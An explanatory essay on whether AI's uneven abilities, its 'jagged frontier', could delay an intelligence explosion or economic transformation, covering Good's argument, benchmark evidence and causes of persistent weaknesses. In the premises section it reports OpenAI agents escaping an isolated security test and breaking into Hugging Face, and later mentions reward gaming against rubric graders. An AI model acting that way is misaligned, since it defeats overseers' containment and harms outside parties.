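# Could AI Stay Superhuman at Some Work and Weak at Other Work for Years, and Would That Delay an Intelligence Explosion?

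## The question and the argument for delay

In late 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) is far better than people at some work and clearly worse at other work. AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, yet AI companies still rely on people for much of the research that goes into new systems. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, completed 26% of research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. People were more closely involved in the rest.

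People seem to matter most for coming up with ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who run the long first stage of a model's training, credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. But some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months later, had emerged in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one researcher had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last.

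Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, or the jagged frontier. If it lasts for years, either of two events central to many expectations about AI might come later than AI's strengths would suggest. One is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The other is a rapid economic transformation, in which output, jobs or growth rates change within a few years by far more than earlier technologies changed them.

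### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building successors. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough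 to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument is about a machine that beats people at all intellectual work. It does not apply to a system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove but picks research directions badly. An obvious fix is to require only that the machine beat people at designing machines. But designing AI involves many different jobs, and a system might beat people at most of them and not the rest, so the same problem arises within AI design.

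A better designer may also be only slightly better, and Ord allows for cases in which the gains from each round quickly fade. The argument also doesn't establish when an intelligence explosion would happen. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In a line from his paper quoted on organism.earth, Good remarked that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people in imagination. Sixty years later, OpenAI's pretraining researchers described nearly the same division, except that machines now also write most of the code.

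### What the terms mean

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines it more strictly, as progress that keeps accelerating even though the amount of computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay the same. The stricter definition is more useful because any company can speed up for a while by buying chips and hiring. AI progress that doubled in pace every year with the same staff and data centres would meet this definition.

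An intelligence explosion could in principle come from better hardware or from better software, meaning algorithms, data and code. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The strongest reason to take the possibility seriously is their estimate of how much research AI could do. Once AI reaches expert level at AI research, at running costs like today's, they estimate that a single leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

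Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, whether people do almost all the work or AI does all of it. By that definition it has already begun, since AI systems write code for training their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, which is better called full recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement may speed up progress by only a fixed factor, without producing an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Tadepalli's simulations, which draw on recent trends, produce an explosion in 49% of runs.

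AI companies use the term "AI research" broadly, to cover all the work of making better models. OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to divide this work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A small project might pass through all six. For example, a researcher might suspect that some training text does harm, design a filter, code it, train a small model on the filtered text, study the scores and report them to the team.

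That project uses three things: human labour, data and computing power, or compute. The labour is the researcher's time, such as the afternoon spent deciding whether the filter is worth testing. The data is what the model learns from, such as the filtered text or the model's own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The compute is the use of chips, as in the small training run. Tadepalli distinguishes compute for training models, for running experiments and for running finished models, including those that act as researchers. A company that hands research to AI therefore saves human labour but needs chips to run the AI researchers.

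This debate often relies on the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours. A system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% still fails half of such tasks, and METR's tasks come from software and research, not from work in general.

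A capability index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates from late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Such an index is useful for tracking the overall pace of progress but nearly useless for studying jaggedness, because a large gain in mathematics alone can move the score as much as a modest gain everywhere.

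### Two events that could be late

People can easily conflate an intelligence explosion with an economic transformation, as Good did. In a 1959 report that Stafforini excerpts, Good wrote in one sentence that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow, people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work any more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats these three developments separately, as an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion.

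The distinction between an intelligence explosion and an economic transformation matters because they would happen in different settings. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a handful of companies whose work is almost entirely digital and where software can often test whether a change has helped. An economic transformation would also have to change work in hospitals, building sites, courts and kitchens. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The economy could also change a great deal without an intelligence explosion. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI abilities froze at their present level, because a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

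So a weakness may delay one event without delaying the other. Clumsy robot hands would slow the automation of plumbing and nursing but would hardly affect the design of training algorithms. Poor judgement about which experiments to run would seriously hinder AI research but would not affect invoice processing.

The economist Noah Smith writes on the blog Noahpinion that artificial general intelligence, or something that deserves the name, is "certainly here" and that the intelligence explosion has already begun, yet "the world remains much the same". He uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Tadepalli does, to mean the rapid progress that everyone can see. Under either definition, though, extraordinary results on mental tasks have not so far brought extraordinary change in daily life.

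### The four premises

The case that jaggedness postpones either event by years has four premises.

1. AI is, or will be, superhuman at many economically valuable tasks.
2. Serious weaknesses elsewhere will last for years.
3. Those weaknesses fall on tasks that AI research, or the economy, cannot do without.
4. People, money, computing power and reorganised work cannot make up for them.

If all four hold, the intelligence explosion or the economic transformation comes years later than it would if AI were just as capable on average but with its abilities spread evenly across tasks. "Superhuman" means better than the best human experts at the task, and a task is economically valuable if someone would pay a person to do it.

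Premise 1 is the least controversial and adds little to the argument for delay. It rules out the explanation that AI is simply not very good yet. The argument works only if the other three premises are all true of the same weakness. Physical dexterity may stay poor for a decade, but AI research can do without it. Research judgement may be essential to AI research but improve within eighteen months. Using dexterity to support premise 2 and judgement to support premise 3 therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would be delayed.

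The disagreement over whether AI's weaknesses will last is mostly about how to read the past. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, questions the common view that jaggedness is a passing phase. Ethan Mollick, who helped to coin the term, suggests in *The Shape of AI* that very capable systems may never quite cover the full range of human tasks. His main example is memory. Current models do not permanently learn from new tasks as a human employee does, and this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. Noahpinion argues instead that the remaining human advantages vanish almost as fast as anyone can identify them. Anthropic's staff likewise suspect that AI systems will acquire research taste, the ability to tell which problems and results matter, just as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a time.

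Premise 3 has some support from inside the industry. OpenAI warns that a failure at any step of the research process can constrain the whole loop, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. One candidate is open-ended research without a clear measure of success. In Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expert reviewers rejected both of the papers that AI agents produced. Anthropic replies that great ideas in AI come years apart anyway, and that most progress in the meantime comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The crux is how much AI progress depends on choosing the right direction, which nobody has measured well.

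Premise 4 is the one people most often leave out, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, considers work whose output is the product of the scores on its separate tasks. If people score 1 on each of two tasks, an AI that also scores 1 on both adds nothing. An AI that scores 1.8 on one task and 0.2 on the other has the same average but produces only 0.36 when working alone. If a person does its weak task, the output is 1.8. When work is easy to split, jaggedness can therefore bring change sooner than even ability would. Coey adds that some messy jobs do not split neatly, and the delay argument depends on those jobs.

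Relying on people may also hinder an intelligence explosion more than an economic transformation, since an economy can rely on human workers for decades and still be transformed. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense has to keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers, so it can rely on them only if the share of research that needs them keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli's model gives the exact condition.

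Under the four premises, AI could keep improving, with scores rising every month, while one persistent weakness delayed the explosion. The eventual change might still be abrupt, because an AI that overcame its last essential weakness would already be superhuman at much other work.

The years between narrow and general superhuman AI may not be calm. Chan and colleagues mention the hopeful possibility that AI will become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. They also report that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, during a security test that should have been isolated, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos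 Preview, whose abilities are also uneven, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project. Defenders now have more trouble patching such flaws fast enough than finding them.

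## What it means for AI ability to be uneven

According to premise 1 of the delay argument, AI is or will be superhuman at many tasks that people pay for. In mathematics, AI has already met the strict standard of beating the best human experts in some cases. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best earlier bound, by the mathematician Julia Stadlmann, was 240. Experts who tested the model without its usual safeguards also found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code inside hardened web browsers, a skill that governments and security firms pay for.

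So premise 1 is true of some tasks. It is harder to tell how many, because the count depends on whom the AI has to beat and which tasks one includes. Those two choices also affect how uneven an AI looks.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues studied knowledge workers using AI. The frontier is the boundary between tasks AI can do and tasks it can't. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. Mollick recalls in *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors wanted a name for this mismatch with human intuition.

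People noticed that AI ability was uneven before they called it "jagged." *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with low-level perception.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the related term "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In a post that The Indian Express quotes, he wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that it isn't always obvious which is which. In people, many abilities are correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, so an employer can infer from an applicant's good degree that the applicant can also follow simple instructions. The same inference goes wrong for AI. A few months after AI systems solved five of the six problems at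 the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, several chatbots recommended walking when the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman asked whether to walk or drive to take a car to a repair shop 50 metres away.

Failures like that have become a poor guide to the newest models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls this "Jagged AGI", and the remaining gaps are more in taste and judgement than in simple errors. He asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first website was accurate, but Mollick found it joyless, and the second attempt came out as a children's game. The model fixed each problem in minutes once he pointed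 it out, but it had detected none of them itself.

### What unevenness is not

AI ability is uneven when AI is far ahead of people on some tasks but behind them on others that people find no harder. A system that is equally mediocre at everything is not uneven, and improving it across the board would be enough to make it useful.

Unreliability is easy to confuse with unevenness. An unreliable system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes experiments at Apple in which researchers added an irrelevant detail to school word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit smaller than average. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems. A person would see the two versions as the same problem, so one could call the drop either unreliability or unevenness on a very fine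 scale.

Letting a system try again often shows whether it is unreliable at a task or unable to do it. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If somebody can easily check the answers, a few more tries remove most of the unreliability, but no number of tries helps with a task the system can't do at all. Repetition doesn't help when answers are hard to check or when one failure does lasting harm, so unreliability on such tasks is itself a weakness. Coey gives the example of a chatbot that triggers a psychotic episode in a single user.

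Slow adoption is also separate from uneven ability. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Mollick notes that even if AI found good drug candidates ten times faster, clinical trials would still have to recruit, dose and monitor patients, and regulators would still have to review the results. These delays would be just as long if AI were equally good at everything, so unevenness does not cause them.

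### Uneven compared with whom?

Nobody is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with a population of people and call it smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. By this definition, whether a model is uneven depends on which people it is compared with and what is measured about them.

An AI that draws a clear but clumsy chart probably does better than a typical adult and worse than a professional designer. In desk work, current AI has few weak spots compared with typical adults but many compared with specialists in each field. The right comparison for the delay argument is with whoever would otherwise do the job, usually a specialist.

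Another common measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes people, and the time horizon depends on it. This measure works fairly well for software, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, a model's success rate does not fall as the human working time rises. Models can't yet transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

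An AI that does slightly worse work than a specialist may still be the better buy if it costs less, and one that does equally good work may not be worth using if it costs as much. In the same test, evaluators allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. Half of the projects had cost their clients $200 or less, so using the full budget on one of those would save at most $50.

Coey observes that people who judge AI by its best work see faster progress than people who judge it by its worst, because every model so far makes basic mistakes somewhere. If AI is very uneven, then by the time its worst work matches people's, its average work will be far better than theirs. In that case, anyone who waits for the last basic mistake to disappear before taking AI seriously will react very late, even though waiting seems cautious.

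### Measuring unevenness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure unevenness instead of relying on anecdotes. The evaluator first chooses a list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, practical skills, such as coding and writing, or tasks for which people actually use AI. The list of cognitive abilities is stable and has only ten to twenty items, but a high score on one may not translate into useful work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 of them. Records of actual use show which tasks are economically important, but only after the fact.

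The evaluator then chooses a human population, either adults in general or experts, and converts each of the model's scores into a z-score. This is the number of standard deviations the score is above the population's average, or below it if the z-score is negative. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. The evaluator caps the z-scores, for example at 3 and −3, so that one very large strength doesn't dominate the result. The list of capped z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. Their standard deviation is the jaggedness index, which is 0 if the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same number of standard deviations on everything.

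Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics z-score | Visual puzzles z-score | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and less uneven, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles. With only two tests, this example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about Gemini. The index also depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The people who take the AIME are strong young mathematicians, whereas the puzzle scores come from a broader group. Most adults would solve almost none of the AIME problems, so compared with them both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics. The index would then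 be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, and both would look considerably more uneven than they do in the table.

The profile is more useful than the index for judging the delay argument. Uneven ability would cause a delay only if AI were below the human level that the work requires in some ability, and the index doesn't show whether it is. Gemini 3 Pro still has an index of 0.91, but it is ahead of the human average on both tests, so neither ability would hold it back in a job that required only average human performance.

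### Three pictures of the future

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the simplest account of AI progress in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It places AI models on a line of human development, with GPT-2 at about the level of a preschool child and GPT-4 at about the level of a clever high-school student. Extending the line leads to an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. That date may be roughly right, but a single line can't show that a model is strong at some work and weak at other work. A student who wins medals in mathematics can be relied on to know that a car has to be driven to the repair shop, but an AI model that does equally well in mathematics may not be.

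In Tomas Pueyo's picture, which Mollick describes, human ability is a roughly fixed area, and AI ability is a jagged shape that grows until it covers that whole area. AI might always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but it would eventually run the vending machine better than any person could. AI would still be uneven then, but premise 2 of the delay argument would be false.

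Colin Fraser drew human and AI ability as shapes that never fully overlap, with AI extending far beyond people in some directions and falling well short of them in others. Mollick thinks this outcome is possible. Morris and colleagues expect AI's abilities to stay uneven, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. They suggest that very uneven AI is more likely to work alongside people, because human skills keep their value where AI is weak. AI with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly.

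Recent evidence supports Pueyo's picture. François Chollet's ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, contains hundreds of game-like puzzles without instructions. Untrained people can solve all of them, but at first the leading AI systems could master none. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI changed two settings for the Astra run, so the gain from the model itself may be smaller than the scores suggest. Still, a weakness that had looked basic disappeared within months.

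In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's work on over 6,000 tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow sets of tasks and concluded that AI mostly improves continuously and broadly. If so, AI's weak areas should improve along with the rest. But the researchers chose text-based tasks that language models could plausibly do, which left out the areas where AI is likely to be weakest.

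The delay argument requires only that AI stay below human level at one important task for several years after surpassing humans at most others, so Fraser's picture need not be true forever. Whether such a lag is likely depends on why the weak spots exist.

### How uneven AI is on paid work

Scores on ordinary benchmarks are a poor measure of unevenness. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The gap may mean the model is better at mathematics, or only that AutomationBench is harder for everyone. OpenAI's GDPval and the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoid this problem by comparing AI's work directly with a paid professional's.

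| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, which professionals based on their own work | 240 real projects by freelancers on the platform Upwork |
| Range | 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large US sectors | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Top score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
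| Newest top score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

In GDPval, a professional from the relevant occupation compares a human's work with an AI's without being told which is which. The average comparison takes over an hour, and the score is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties. Some models have a recognisable style, so the comparison isn't perfectly blind. Experts also agree with one another only 71% of the time. For the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails.

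OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. The same model did so on only 6.3% of the freelance projects.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) give two reasons for the low scores on the freelance projects: their length and the kind of output they require. The second explanation fits better. The Center for AI Safety later found that success doesn't fall with human working time, so length is unlikely to be the main reason. GDPval mostly calls for research and writing. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by eye or ear, so it leans heavily towards design, animation and sound, where AI models are weaker than they are with text. Such projects also require skilled use of professional software. For one of them, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and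 realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. It made an attractive image with an image generator, but the 3D model that the image was supposed to be based on was malformed.

Testing conditions once explained part of the gap, because early systems had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newer scores, including GPT-5.5's, are still low even though the evaluators allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work.

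Neither percentage is the share of paid work that AI can do. Both tests give the AI everything it needs at the start, whereas employees often have to find out what their client or manager wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. GDPval also leaves out work that relies on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or talking to other people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve direct contact with clients. GDPval's 84.9% doesn't meet the strict standard of premise 1, because it includes ties and because the human opponents were experienced professionals, averaging 14 years in their field, rather than the best in the world.

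Both sets of scores are probably out of date. The Remote Labor Index has no score for any model newer than Fable 5, although models have improved quickly at related skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has moved to a second version of GDPval with longer workflows, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

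Better automatic grading would make it easier to keep up, but AI is also bad at grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match the human evaluators' overall pass rate of 3.3% on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score human evaluators gave it. Judging the work properly requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which the models still do badly.

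Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own staff's work provide some evidence that the newest models' abilities are uneven. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer made a simple one. Epoch counts 65% as a failure, since a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. But it has dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets that right the first time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index,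 and none met the standard for employees.

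## Why weak spots might last and why they might close

The models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard today is weak evidence that their weaknesses will last. Whether serious weaknesses will last for years, as premise 2 of the delay argument claims, depends on what causes them. If a model is bad at a task because its developer never trained it on that kind of task, the next model may be good at it, but a weakness that comes from how companies build and train all their models will probably last longer.

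Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave the fullest account of such causes in a talk in Berkeley in October 2025. She argued that AI will gain different abilities at different times, so people should pay more attention to the order in which they arrive and the gaps between them, and less to the end point. She accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive before then.

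Toner suggests weak spots might last where results are hard to check, context is hard to put into text, adversaries are involved, or the work depends on physical presence or human relationships. Other writers add that AI lacks lasting memory. Some people respond to all of these reasons by predicting that AI will automate AI research and then fix its weaknesses, but this assumes that the weaknesses won't stop it from doing the research.

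### Work that is hard to check

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, companies improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a checker gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A program can compute the reward in mathematics by comparing the model's answer with the correct one, and in coding by running the model's code against a set of tests.

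The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, and the score tracks quality closely and shows which of two solutions is better. By contrast, a diet of bison and broccoli is quick to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

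Toner's examples are more ordinary. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell why. Planning children's summers means fitting together camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans. Neither task has a correct answer to check against, although planning a summer isn't especially intellectually demanding.

Easy checking also helps after training, while the AI is working. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how an AI can write tests for a piece of software, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. In two large software projects, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work after an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders. The same set-up did much worse on an AI research task where the existing solution was already good and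 further progress required good ideas. It made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

The main reply is that companies can create rewards for work that has no answer key. They usually do this with *rubrics*, or written grading criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys ways of training models with them. A rubric for the summer plan might require that no child be in two places at once, that every camp be accredited and that the total stay within budget. A second AI model grades each plan against the rubric.

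Training a model on rubric scores works well only if the grader is reliable. A company that used scores from the Center for AI Safety's overly generous AI judge would have rewarded a lot of bad work. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that scoring answers one criterion at a time leaves training open to reward gaming, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the job well. It proposes having the grader compare two answers directly instead. Researchers told MIT Sloan that a grader and a model that share assumptions can also reinforce each other's errors.

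A different reply is that how hard a task is to check depends partly on the current models, not just on the task. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports an experiment in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce a 2018 paper on AI safety. In that paper, two AI debaters argue over which digit an image shows, one defending the true answer and the other a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. Each model made three attempts, and a correct reproduction had to meet 14 requirements.

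Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when scored as pass or fail, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so bad that a checker would have had nothing to grade, so in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Research judgement might also be improving in ways that pass-or-fail scores don't show. However, the list of 14 requirements could be written only because the paper already existed, and nobody can write such a list for a research direction that no one has tried.

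Tasks can also be hard to check for different reasons, and a commenter on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* expects AI to automate those that are only expensive to check much sooner than the rest. For example, a large training run is expensive but ends with a clear measurement, whereas people may never agree on whether a strategy was wise.

### Context that nobody has written down

An AI model works from its context window, the text and other material it can take into account at once. A codebase suits it well because all of it is text. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages research money at Georgetown. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, know which guidance documents are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email, call or message them. The job also depends on staying on good terms with those people so that they will help.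 Toner doubts that an AI system built to do this job at Georgetown would work at another university without a lot of new effort.

Two parts of this obstacle are shrinking. Several models now have context windows of one to two million tokens (word fragments), and two million tokens is about the length of 25 novels, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. AI has also become much better at operating software. TinyFish (2026), citing Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, compared with 72% for people.

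Awkward portals are therefore unlikely to protect the Georgetown job for long. The knowledge in people's heads is harder to give to an AI. An organisation can write it down or let the AI ask questions, but every organisation has to do this for itself and keep it up to date. This seems more likely to slow AI's spread through the economy than to create a weakness no model can overcome.

### Memory and learning on the job

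A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Tuesday. An AI model can't learn from its mistakes in the same way because its weights don't change after release. It can only save notes and read them later.

Companies keep the weights fixed partly because training on new material tends to overwrite what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still happens in large language models. The human brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while another region, the neocortex, changes slowly.

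AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach AI to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) sees this as evidence of the problem. He argues that this training would be pointless if the companies were close to an AI that learned as people do, because such an AI could pick up these skills at work.

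*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI systems gain from experience. In one of its six domains, an AI answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores better if it uses fewer, so it should improve as it learns the layout. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats to test whether it discards outdated knowledge.

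They ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every question, and calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that learned nothing would score 0, and one that used its experience perfectly would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its context window scored highest, at 0.25. The same model with a notepad for its own notes scored 0.18, and ACE, a more elaborate memory system and the most expensive one tested, scored 0.09. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

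*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests AI on work that is closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same professional role, and the AI must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. A low completion rate could mean that the system learns badly or just that the assignments are hard, so the comparison by Asawa and colleagues is better evidence about learning.

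Some AI researchers expected this weakness to be gone by now. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning, the field's name for this ability, would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The two tests suggest it was still unsolved when they were run, though neither top scorer was among the newest models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle.

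However, AI may not need to change its weights to learn on the job. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could serve much the same purpose without a theoretical breakthrough. The result from Asawa and colleagues gives this some support, since plain history beat the special memory systems. But plain history still captured only a quarter of the possible gain.

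Changing the weights directly has also become more plausible. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that, in work published in November, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In a separate experiment that month, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself and raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not carry over to the next, as they would have to for learning on the job. Fazl Barez of Oxford University said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably edit weights this way only because its training included human-led experiments of the same kind.

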